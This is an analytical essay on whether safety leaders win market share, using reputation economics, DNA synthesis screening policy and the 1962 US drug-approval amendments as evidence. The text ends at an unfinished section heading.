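# Do safety-leading companies become market leaders? Evidence from gene synthesis, pharmaceuticals, medical devices, cybersecurity and AI

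## How safety could win or lose a market

Making products safer costs money, and economists have long asked whether buyers reward companies for it. Some people argue that the more careful companies, and countries, end up leading their markets. They say this of made-to-order DNA, where the leading suppliers are supposedly also the safest. A related argument is that large drug companies gain from strict drug law. These patterns may well be real, but they don't yet show that safety caused the commercial success. Theory offers about as many reasons for a careful seller to lose customers as to gain them.

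A *safety leader* is a company or country whose safety practice is stricter than its rivals' by a stated measure, such as the share of orders it checks or the length of its trials. A *market leader* has one of the largest shares of sales in a defined market. The measure and the market need to be specified because any large company could count as a safety leader under a vague enough measure, and any careful company could count as a market leader in a narrow enough market.

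An *assurance regime* is the set of rules, tests, audits and certificates that outsiders use to establish that a product is safe. It usually includes a *minimum standard*, the level of safety every seller must reach to sell legally. If the authorities enforce the minimum, it affects market share only by keeping some sellers out, because every legal seller meets it and none can use it to win customers from another. A company that wants to beat its legal rivals on safety has to exceed the minimum, and customers are free to ignore the extra safety.

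### Buyers who can see safety, and buyers who have to trust

Buyers who prefer safer products, and know which ones those are, will refuse dangerous ones or pay less for them, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. But safety can be hard to judge even after purchase, and Shapiro (1980) uses safety features as his example of this problem in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. A driver who never crashes, for instance, doesn't find out how well the airbag works.

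Concern for reputation keeps sellers honest about quality only if they earn enough profit on future sales. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows this by assuming that no court enforces a promise about quality, but that buyers talk to one another for free, so a seller who cheats one customer loses all of them. At a competitive price, which just covers cost, an honest seller makes no extra profit on future sales and so gives up nothing by losing them, while a dishonest seller makes a one-time gain by passing off cheap goods as good ones. Sellers therefore keep their promises only if the price is far enough above the costs they could recover by leaving the business that the discounted profit on all future sales exceeds the gain from cheating.

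Such a price usually exists. At a real interest rate of 5 per cent, Klein and Leffler need to assume only that a cheat cannot raise output by more than twenty times what an honest seller would make. The idea is old. They quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earned high wages because customers entrusted them with precious metals.

Shapiro reduced the premium to a formula:

price = cost + r × (cost − cost of the minimum quality)

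Here r is the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. It also stands in for anything that delays buyers in learning about quality, such as rare purchases or defects that take years to show. Suppose the safe version of a product costs 5 more to make than the legal minimum, and r is 10 per cent. If every buyer learns the truth after one purchase, the seller needs a premium of 0.50 on top of the extra 5. If the truth comes out only one time in ten, r is in effect ten times larger and the premium rises to 5, as much as the added safety cost. An honest seller therefore has to charge much more for safety that buyers can rarely verify, even if its reputation is spotless. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) found that when sellers choose quality once and for all, the quality buyers can rightly come to expect is lower than they would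 get with full information.

A good reputation can raise a company's price without raising its market share. In Shapiro's basic model, every company sells exactly one unit, so reputation affects its price but not its sales, and some buyers respond to the premium by choosing a lower-quality product. He points out that a good reputation need not bring market power, so a safety leader could charge high prices and still be small. In Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), good sellers do end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. That works for restaurants, but it should work much less well when failures are so rare that hardly any customer of a good or bad seller experiences one.

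Countries can have reputations too. *Export Industry Policy and Reputational Comparative Advantage* (Chisik, 2001) models otherwise identical countries that buyers correctly believe have different proportions of good producers. In the model, these reputations can determine which products a country specialises in. The reputations are self-fulfilling, so a country can have a better one without having started out better at making or testing products.

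Where buyers can neither see safety nor learn it from experience, someone else may vouch for it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as institutions that arise to deal with uncertainty about quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name gives disappointed customers a way to punish the seller. Certificates serve a similar purpose, and are most credible when the certifier loses money by being wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of car insurers, which jointly fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and has an interest in the comparison.) Unlike a pass-or-fail certificate, a rating on a scale can reward the best seller for exceeding the pass mark.

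### Rules that remove rivals

A *market-access rule* is a law or purchasing condition that shuts non-compliant sellers out of all or part of a market. Such a rule can increase the safer company's sales even if no customer values its safety.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a leading company might want a mandatory product standard. Driving out competitors by selling below cost is slow, and the largest seller loses the most money while it lasts. Raising competitors' costs is cheaper, and a mandatory standard may exclude them at almost no cost to the leader. The leader can gain even if its rivals stay in business, because higher costs make them produce less, and it can then take the sales or raise its price. For the leader to profit, the rule has to raise the price it can charge for its present output by more than it raises its own average cost. Hviid and Olczak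 have since extended the argument from costs per unit to fixed costs, which fall hardest on small sellers because they have fewer units to spread them over.

Some companies seem to have used innovation to push for stricter rules. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes how Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter energy rules, which openly annoyed a vice-president at its competitor Maytag. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule, and some analysts suspected it of hoping to speed up rules that rivals could not meet. These examples are environmental and the motives are partly guesswork, but they fit Puller's model, in which customers are indifferent to the improvement and all the benefit goes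 to other people.

A higher minimum standard can also hurt a safety leader, though. In Shapiro's formula, the premium depends on the gap between the seller's cost and the cost of meeting the minimum. Suppose the law tightens until the safe version costs only 2 more than the cheapest legal one. The premium in the hard-to-detect case falls from 5 to 2, and a company that spent years building a good name takes a capital loss. Later theory makes this result less certain. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, added random cost shocks that tempt some reputable companies to cheat, as happens in practice, and found that a higher minimum could then raise or lower the price of good products.

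So it is hard to tell whether a leader supports stricter rules out of real concern or because it expects them to hurt rivals more. The economist Leland found that minimum standards can raise welfare in some markets where buyers know less than sellers, but that an industry setting its own standard is likely to set it too high.

### How a careful seller loses

Most obviously, safety raises costs and takes time. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, write that developing AI responsibly can mean losing the advantage of being first to market, declining to build lucrative products and limiting performance, for example by capping a self-driving car's speed. But they also note that followers can copy the pioneer's research, watch what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Delay can therefore hurt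 or help a company, depending on the industry.

A less obvious danger is adverse selection, in which good sellers lose to bad ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that it can stop trade entirely. In his example, the cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p, so nobody will pay p. If the price drops, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them and the same calculation applies at the new price, until no cars are traded.

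Trade in Akerlof's model would not collapse if buyers valued the cars at more than twice what owners did, or if owners knew as little as buyers about the cars' quality. The part of the model that applies to safety is the disadvantage to better sellers, who bear the cost of a good product but receive only the price of an average one.

Buyers in that case want safety they cannot see, but often the person in danger is someone other than the buyer. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with suspect brake calipers. The owner of such a car has a reason to pay for better brakes, but a pedestrian it might hit has no part in the sale. Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties, such as a core meltdown at a nuclear power plant, and argues that market pressure partly substitutes for liability law in protecting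 customers but does so much less for third parties.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't cut safety to a minimum, even though their industry puts a premium on speed. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces together penalize established industries for their failures. They did not test this explanation.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two companies sell the same product, and one makes it safer at an extra cost of c per unit. Buyers would pay v more for the safer version if they could see the whole difference, but they can detect only a fraction q of it, so they will pay only qv more. The safer company must charge c more to break even, so it wins when qv is greater than c.

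Let c be 5 and v be 8. At q = 0.75 buyers will pay 6 extra, and the safer company wins. At q = 0.5 they will pay 4, and it loses. The products are identical in the two cases; the break-even point is q = 0.625, and anything that moves buyers across it, a trusted test for instance, decides the market. If only outsiders are at risk, v is close to zero and the safer company loses at any q. Perfect information would then tell buyers about a danger they have no selfish reason to pay to avoid. (The sum leaves out Shapiro's premium, which would raise the bar further.)

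Suppose a large public purchaser adopts a market-access rule that reserves 40 of the 100 units of demand for compliant sellers, and q is 0.5. The safer company, which had no sales before the rule, now sells 40 units, and would do so even if v were zero. Whether it keeps all 40 depends on what compliance would cost the rival. If the rival can also comply for 5 a unit, it will make a safe version for the reserved 40 and keep selling the cheap one to the other 60. The safety leader then shares the smaller part of the market with the rival. If compliance would cost the rival 9 a unit, the safety leader can charge nearly 9 extra and keep the 40 to itself. The rule gives no further benefit to a company that spends another 3 a unit to exceed it, so that company would still have to persuade buyers to pay for the extra safety.

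The example treats safety as a cost per unit. But much of the cost is fixed, such as research or a testing laboratory, so it is lower per unit for companies that sell more. A safety programme costing 1 million adds 1 per unit for a company selling a million units and 10 per unit for a company selling 100,000. If buyers will pay 6 extra per unit, the large company gains 5 on each unit and the small one loses 4, however committed its managers are to safety.

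### Four ways to explain the same correlation

Suppose, then, that the largest companies in some industry really are the safest. There are four broad explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

1. Safety brings share. Customers saw the safety, or trusted the name or the certificate, and bought more.
2. Share pays for safety. This is *reverse causation*: the companies became safe because they were large.
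3. A third factor drives both. Good managers or better machinery may cut defects and win sales at the same time.
4. A rule excluded the rest.

A good deal of theory supports reverse causation. Besides the fixed-cost argument, Trout notes that companies with few assets take less care because they could never pay for a disaster in full, and cites strong evidence of this from environmental liability. Klein and Leffler add that a diversified company needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because customers who feel cheated over one product can drop its whole range. Trust may therefore cost large companies less. Shapiro also describes a possible third factor. He says one main reason companies differ in quality is that some find it easier to produce, as a repair shop with expensive machinery does. He sets such differences aside to study reputation alone, which anyone working with real companies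 cannot do.

The timing of changes in safety practice and market share helps to distinguish the four explanations. If safety increases market share, a company should adopt strict practices before it grows, and it should grow most among buyers who can observe the difference. If market share funds safety, a company that grew for an unrelated reason, such as a patent or a merger, should tighten its practices afterwards. If a rule drives the link, market share should shift when the rule takes effect and only where it applies, and companies that far exceed the rule should gain no more than those that just meet it. A third factor that drives both safety and market share is harder to detect. The best sign of one is that the correlation weakens among companies with similar equipment, management and money.

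The order of events can also mislead, because a company that expects to grow may hire its safety staff first, and one that expects a new rule may comply years early. Stronger evidence comes from a *natural experiment*, in which an event or a difference in rules separates otherwise similar groups much as an experiment would. For example, a law might bind sellers in one country but not similar sellers next door, or one of two similar competitors might have a sudden safety failure. In the second case, both companies must still be able to supply the market, since customers may leave a company only because it has nothing to sell.

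The choice of sample also matters, because a list of today's market leaders leaves out any careful company that cheaper rivals drove out of business. If safety helped a few companies and caused many others to fail, a study of the survivors could still find that the leaders are safe.

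## Gene synthesis: screening DNA orders and the largest suppliers

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences their customers submit. Drug and vaccine developers depend on the service, but someone with enough skill could also use it to assemble a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore *screen* orders by checking both the sequence and the customer before making anything. Screening mostly protects people who have no part in the sale. A laboratory that orders a harmless gene receives the same gene whether or not its supplier screens, so it has little selfish reason to pay for the checks.

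### How a supplier screens an order

For the customer check, staff look at publications, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists to establish that the buyer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The sequence check uses software to automatically compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The US government's 2024 screening framework asked suppliers to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) but let them choose the software (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025).

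If the software flags a sequence, people investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA, according to *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack, who wrote it, is chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. Flagged orders are often legitimate, since laboratories study pathogens for good reasons.

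Screening software costs little. Free programs can screen thousands of base pairs a second, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, rejects the idea that any supplier still finds sequence screening too expensive. The guide was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds DNA screening projects and wants them to succeed. Skilled labour is the larger expense. In a study the guide cites, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, the manual check would take 7 to 20 per cent of the sale and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

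Suppliers also face a burden that is harder to measure in dollars. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, interviewed DNA suppliers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. Suppliers worried that they were spending more on it than their competitors, which suggests they didn't expect the extra spending to bring in customers. Scientists complained that they couldn't predict which sequences a supplier would flag or what paperwork would clear a flagged order. A buyer who has lost a week to a false alarm may well prefer a less careful supplier next time.

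### The Consortium and the claim about market leaders

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and received it at a London flat. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that three years later, after much discussion among scientists, companies and governments, five major suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They wrote a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which the Consortium updated in 2017, and members commit to screening both sequences and customers. Members now range from startups to multinationals and include Chinese companies. No outside body enforces the protocol, and Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system.

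Anemone Franz, a biosecurity researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, writes in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (Washington Examiner, February 2026) that American companies that "lead in safety and security also command the largest market shares". She doesn't name the companies or say how she measured their safety. She also doesn't explicitly say that safety won them their customers, although she goes on to argue that suppliers see good governance as protecting their business.

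*Competitive Compliance*, which Franz had co-written two weeks earlier, instead attributes the leaders' position to manufacturing methods that get cheaper with volume. Hovde and her co-authors call this advantage the biggest barrier to new entrants so far, ahead of the cost of screening. They name IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher as controlling a significant portion of the market for bulk DNA.

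Dozens of smaller companies sell long or complex sequences, and screening doesn't seem to decide which of them succeed either. Such DNA is so difficult and expensive to make that screening is a small part of the total cost, and Hovde and colleagues conclude that "screening efficiency is not a significant determinant of success". Efficiency here refers to how cheaply a company screens, so customers could still care how thoroughly it screens. But the same passage lists quality, price and speed of delivery as the main things suppliers compete on, and the list doesn't include screening.

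The order of events is also evidence against the idea that these companies grew because of their safety practices. The Consortium's founders were already major suppliers when they agreed on a common protocol. Some may have screened carefully for years before that, so the timing isn't conclusive. But it fits at least as well with the possibility that growth led to screening, since a large supplier can more easily afford a screening team. Neither Franz's article nor the January report gives an example of small companies that adopted strict screening and then outgrew similar rivals.

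GenScript may or may not count as an American safety leader, depending on whether the test is ownership, headquarters or place of manufacture. It sells to American laboratories and also makes DNA in China, and in 2023 it announced an expansion of its plant in Zhenjiang.

### Where the 55 per cent comes from

Franz's article and the January report both give the United States 55 per cent of the world market. The January report links to a market-research company, and the URL contains "North America" and "54.61". Fortune Business Insights' *DNA Synthesis Market Size, Share, Growth* gives 54.61 per cent as North America's share in 2025. An earlier edition, *DNA Synthesis Market Size, Share & Industry Analysis* (2025), gives 55.04 per cent for 2024, or $2.51 billion out of $4.56 billion. Both publications therefore appear to have attributed North America's share to the United States alone.

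North America's large market share also seems to reflect who buys synthetic DNA more than who makes it. Fortune Business Insights attributes the region's lead mainly to demand for precision medicine and strong research facilities. If sales are counted by the buyer's location, a Chinese company's sale to a laboratory in Boston adds to the North American total.

Other companies' estimates are lower. The January report takes its value for the US market, $1.60 billion in 2024, from Precedence Research. Precedence Research's *DNA Synthesis Market Size to Surpass USD 29.98 Billion By 2034* puts the world market that year at $4.97 billion, which would make the US share about 32 per cent. It gives North America "more than 40%". Market.us' *DNA Synthesis Market to Reach USD 13.6 Billion by 2033* puts North America at 39.7 per cent in 2023. IFP, which counts companies instead of sales, places 33 per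 cent of roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. American suppliers might still have the largest share of sales, because a few of them are very big, but these figures don't prove that they do.

### How much DNA goes unscreened

Hovde and colleagues report that, by experts' estimates, 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Nobody has measured this share directly. The figure seems to come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks. NTI estimates that Consortium members have 80 per cent of the market and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. That inference holds only if every member screens every order, no other supplier screens any, and members' share of orders matches their share of sales.

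The estimate has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. A poster by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) gives 80 per cent as the share of *suppliers* that have agreed to screen. That is a much stronger claim, because a few large companies could make 80 per cent of sales, while 80 per cent of suppliers would be about 160 companies. IFP treats covering more than 80 per cent of companies as a goal for 2030, and says that voluntary screening has not yet reached a critical mass of suppliers.

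Some suppliers that say they screen orders have turned out not to do it well enough. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP reports that several unpublished tests, developed with help from industry and governments, support the general finding. The guide reports that its own team received a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office without being asked any questions.

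The testers have kept these results private to avoid revealing weaknesses, and they want to keep doing so. IFP argues that screening deters attackers best when they can't tell which suppliers do it, so a public list of careful suppliers, though useful as a commercial incentive, would also show attackers which suppliers to avoid. This is reasonable, but secrecy makes it harder for suppliers to profit from being careful, because customers can't tell precisely how careful they are. It also prevents anyone outside a small circle from checking whether the largest suppliers are the safest.

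Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that suppliers' screening software missed. After the developers updated the software, it missed about 3 per cent of the problematic sequences in later tests. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep working, so many of the missed designs may have posed no danger. IFP also notes that the design tools dated from around 2023. AI has improved a great deal since then. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further fixes.

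Franz sees the Microsoft episode as a sign that the industry is willing to fix its faults quickly, which seems fair. But software developers made the fix, and any supplier that used the updated tools could benefit. Some vendors now sell the entire screening process, including customer checks, which Hovde and colleagues call "compliance in a box". If a small company can buy much the same screening as a large one, a lead in screening will be hard to keep.

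### Why suppliers ask for regulation

Gammack admits that it is unusual for companies to ask the government to regulate them, but explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn business away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. Franz, in the article that links safety with market share, also says that companies that invest in robust screening bear costs that less conscientious competitors avoid. If safety won customers on its own, the safest suppliers would have less reason to want their competitors to match them.

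(Gammack's company does have commercial ties to a market leader. Ansa and IDT sell complex DNA through a shared ordering system, as SelectScience's *IDT and Ansa expand access to complex DNA* describes. His complaint about lost orders is plausible, but he gives no figures for them.)

IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* argues that as DNA gets cheaper, screening will make up a larger part of a supplier's costs, and companies that screen will find it harder to compete with those that don't. Cheaper customer checks could offset this. AI seems to allow a tenfold cut in the cost of these checks, which would offset a lot of it.

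Price competition from China adds to the pressure. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies increasingly order low-cost bulk DNA from Chinese suppliers. The interviews also suggest that many buyers choose on price and know little about how the supplier screens. Only one Chinese company had declared by January 2026 that it complied with the US framework, although others belong to the Consortium and say they screen. IFP credits the leading Chinese suppliers with significant progress on biosecurity.

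One supplier's screening also does little good by itself. IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to model an attacker who tries one supplier after another. Raising the proportion of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent barely changed the attacker's chances. The benefit rose quickly only after coverage passed 50 or 60 per cent, provided that the screening worked and the attacker couldn't tell which suppliers screened. A public-spirited customer who pays extra for a careful supplier in a mostly careless market therefore does very little to make anyone safer.

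Suppliers do share one selfish motive for screening orders, which is to protect the industry's reputation. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives fear even a near miss could be devastating if the public blamed DNA suppliers. But the damage would fall on careful and careless companies alike, so each has a reason to let the others pay for prevention. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so no supplier has suffered a public failure that would show whether customers leave.

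A British cost-benefit estimate gives some idea of how much of the value of screening goes to outsiders. Each £1 spent on mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would bring an estimated £3.50 of benefit by making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely. IFP, which credits the estimate to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, puts the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years. If the two figures describe the same scenario, screening would cost about £60 million a year and bring about £210 million in benefits.

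The estimate assumes a mandate for sequences of more than 50 base pairs, and counts avoided economic damage as well as lives and health. It depends heavily on how likely a biological attack or accident is and how much screening would reduce that risk, and there is no record of past attacks with synthetic DNA from which to estimate either. Hovde and colleagues say the case for screening holds under conservative assumptions about its effectiveness. But the £3.50 benefit goes to society at large, and a supplier that voluntarily spends the £1 can't charge the public for it.

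### Federal money as a condition of sale

The US government can set conditions on how customers spend its grants, even if it can't easily make them care about screening. The 2024 framework told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins centre's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied, and nobody tested them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered that the framework be revised or replaced.

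Even this weak rule seems to have changed what some suppliers did. IFP spoke to a German company that started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* is a declaration of the same kind, from a company with European roots. The German case is a single anecdote, but the sequence of events is unusually clear. The rule gave customers a reason to ask about screening, and the supplier improved its screening to keep their business.

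On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards and test both screeners and suppliers, rather than relying on companies' own statements that they comply.

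Buyers face penalties too. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Purchasing departments will probably take that more seriously than a general appeal to biosecurity. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, although NIST's work depends on Congress funding it.

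The government will also publish a list of Adherent Suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This resembles the public list that IFP warned against, since attackers can use it as easily as honest customers can. A pass-or-fail list also doesn't show which suppliers screen far better than the standard requires.

Private buyers remain free to ignore the policy. A supplier that serves both private and federally funded buyers may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, though the policy doesn't require this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Comparing the two groups of buyers could eventually provide good evidence of whether screening rules move market share. If they do, Adherent Suppliers should gain much more among federally funded laboratories after October 2027 than among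 private ones. If careful suppliers gain equally in both groups, something other than the purchasing rule explains the gains.

### Would a mandate entrench the largest suppliers?

Some policymakers suspect that large suppliers support a universal mandate because it would burden smaller rivals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, among the policy's main challenges. It also counts the industry's support for binding rules as one source of the policy's political momentum.

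Hovde and colleagues find the worry largely unpersuasive because screening tools are cheap or free, many suppliers already serve federally funded customers, and the market has too many competitors for one group to control the rules. They also suggest less paperwork for startups that already know their customers from working closely with them. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory screening, but the argument about free tools holds up well because it is hard to drive out a rival by requiring it to use free software.

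The other costs are less evenly spread. According to IFP, manual customer checks have been laborious enough to deter some smaller suppliers from screening at all. Audits and keeping records for eight years will have some fixed costs however few orders a company takes. Elsewhere in their report, Hovde and colleagues argue that screening may be better value in the United States than in Britain because larger American companies can spread fixed costs over more orders. For the same reason, large American companies have an advantage over small American ones, though it may be slight, especially in specialised markets where making the DNA costs far more than checking the order.

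The report's predictions about Chinese competitors contain a similar tension. It predicts that a mandate will strengthen American suppliers against cheaper and less secure foreign ones. But if compliance is as cheap as it says, a Chinese supplier can comply too and go on undercutting American prices. The mandate would protect American companies for long only if foreign suppliers found it much harder to comply, perhaps because they could not satisfy American inspectors. Hovde and colleagues recognise that Chinese companies will either lose American business or prove that they meet the standard. The second outcome would be good for security but would do much less for American market share.

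### The state of the law in late 2026

The main attempt to cover private buyers is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced in early 2026 by Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat). It would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders. It would also set up formal checks that suppliers meet the standard, known as *conformity assessment*, which would include audits and simulated attacks. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

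Congress had not passed a universal mandate by mid-November 2026. NTI wants the sponsors of the Senate and House bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, to agree on one text and aim to enact it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Until a law is enacted, the purchasing rule depends on executive policy, which a later president could revise. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that such reversals could weaken the market incentive to screen, because suppliers have less reason to invest in meeting a condition that may soon disappear. California has considered its own bill, AB 1864, but Gammack would prefer a single federal standard to differing state rules.

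The proposed EU Biotech Act would loosen many rules for the industry but includes DNA screening as a core security provision. Britain has named mandatory screening a priority, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. When IFP reviewed these efforts in June 2026, governments had not yet brought into force the mandates that suppliers were asking for.

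## Drug approval: which companies and countries gained from strict rules

Drug companies already face the kind of mandate DNA suppliers are asking for. Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and other rich countries have similar rules. People have drawn two lessons from this history. The first is that strict laws helped the largest drug companies. The evidence for this is fairly good, but these companies may or may not have been careful. The second is that countries with strict rules ended up with the strongest drug industries, which is much harder to show.

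### What the 1962 amendments required

From 1938, an American company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had 180 days to reject it. Congress later held hearings on the pricing and advertising of drugs that might not work. Thalidomide then caused birth defects in Europe while the FDA was still reviewing it, and in 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Danzon and Keuffel (2007), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, write that the 1962 rules are still largely in force.

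The 1962 amendments strengthened the safety requirements and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Companies usually do this with a trial that randomly assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing who received which. The amendments also removed the 180-day limit, gave the FDA authority over clinical testing and manufacturing, and restricted promotion to approved uses. The FDA had previously judged research after companies finished it, but now it took an active part in the research, as Cockburn, Henderson and colleagues explain in *Pharmaceuticals and Biotechnology*.

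As a minimum standard, the law could change market shares only if some companies could bear the cost of compliance more easily than others.

### Fewer new drugs

Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. The figures count only drugs with a new active ingredient, and come from a 1978 study by the economists Grabowski and Vernon and a colleague. A supporter of the law could reply that the missing drugs were the useless ones. But in that case new drugs should have kept most of their share of sales, and it fell from 20.0 per cent to 5.5 per cent, about as steeply as their number. (This isn't decisive. The hearings had complained that advertising was selling drugs of doubtful value, so high sales before 1962 don't prove that the drugs were good.)

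Researchers may also have run out of easier discoveries in the 1960s, and thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required. To separate these causes from the amendments, Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a control. Britain had a strong research-based industry, the same science and the same alarm over thalidomide, but it didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971.

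Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity, measured as the number of new drugs for a given amount of earlier research spending, fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law roughly halved American productivity. The study estimates that the law multiplied the research cost of each new drug by 2.3.

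Danzon and Keuffel think the comparison probably understates the law's effect. The United States was the largest drug market, so stricter American rules would also have discouraged research by British companies that hoped to sell there. Britain had also tightened its safety rules by 1964, although Grabowski and his colleagues found no statistical link between those rules and the flow of new drugs.

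However, the law can't explain everything that happened later. The average time from a drug's first patent application to FDA approval rose from 3.5 years in the 1950s to almost 6 in the 1960s and 14 in the mid-1980s, so much of the increase came long after 1962.

### Peltzman's verdict

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to weigh the benefits of the efficacy requirement against its costs. He reasoned that if the rule had raised the quality of new drugs, those launched after 1962 should have taken more of the market from older drugs than earlier launches had. He found little sign of this. He also estimated what patients lost because fewer new drugs appeared, and concluded that this loss far exceeded the benefit.

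Critics, including the economist Peter Temin, questioned Peltzman's methods. Peltzman attributed the whole decline in new drugs to the amendments, which overstates their cost if other causes contributed, as the British figures suggest. His measure of benefit also relies on doctors and patients recognising a better drug and switching to it, but Congress had acted because it believed they often couldn't. If they had been buying worthless drugs before 1962, those drugs could have reached the same market share as good ones, and his test would barely detect the benefit of removing them.

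Danzon and Keuffel still call his study the only significant attempt to weigh the 1962 law's benefits against its harms. But he examined whether patients gained, and even a law that harmed patients could have helped some companies.

### The largest companies gained

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) sorted American drug companies by research spending and used British productivity trends to isolate the effect of FDA rules. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies suffered only moderate reductions, and the sales they gained from reduced competition apparently more than offset these losses.

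Fixed costs probably explain why the law favored large companies, since a trial large enough to satisfy the FDA costs about the same however well the drug sells. A company with many drugs in development could also survive the failure of one. This resembles the theory of raising rivals' costs, but Thomas's result doesn't depend on large companies having wanted the law.

Strict approval rules also protected established drugs from generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Until 1984 the maker of a generic had to run its own extensive human trials, and generics held only 2 per cent of the American market in 1980, according to Cockburn and colleagues. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic companies show instead that their product was chemically and biologically equivalent to the original. Generics rose from 19 per cent of prescriptions that year to more than half by the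 early 2000s. State laws that let pharmacists substitute generics, and insurers who rewarded them for it, contributed to this growth, but it still suggests that the trial requirement had protected the original sellers well after their patents expired.

None of this shows that safer companies beat less safe ones. Thomas ranked companies by size, and a large company would have gained from the law even if its safety practices were mediocre. The leading companies had also become leaders before the 1962 law, which was harder on their smaller competitors. *Techno-nationalism and capability development in the global pharmaceuticals industry, 1918–1970* (Godley, Buckley and Joseph, 2025) reports that by 1957 about 20 companies accounted for nearly all American sales of antibiotics, tranquillisers and cortisone products.

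A strict minimum standard made entry expensive but didn't prevent it when newcomers had a new technology and investors to pay for the trials. Thousands of small companies entered the industry in the two decades before 2007, under rules at least as demanding as those of the 1960s. Cockburn and colleagues attribute their entry to publicly funded university research and a financial climate that favoured new firms, many of which used genetic engineering to make proteins as drugs.

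### Why large companies got faster approvals

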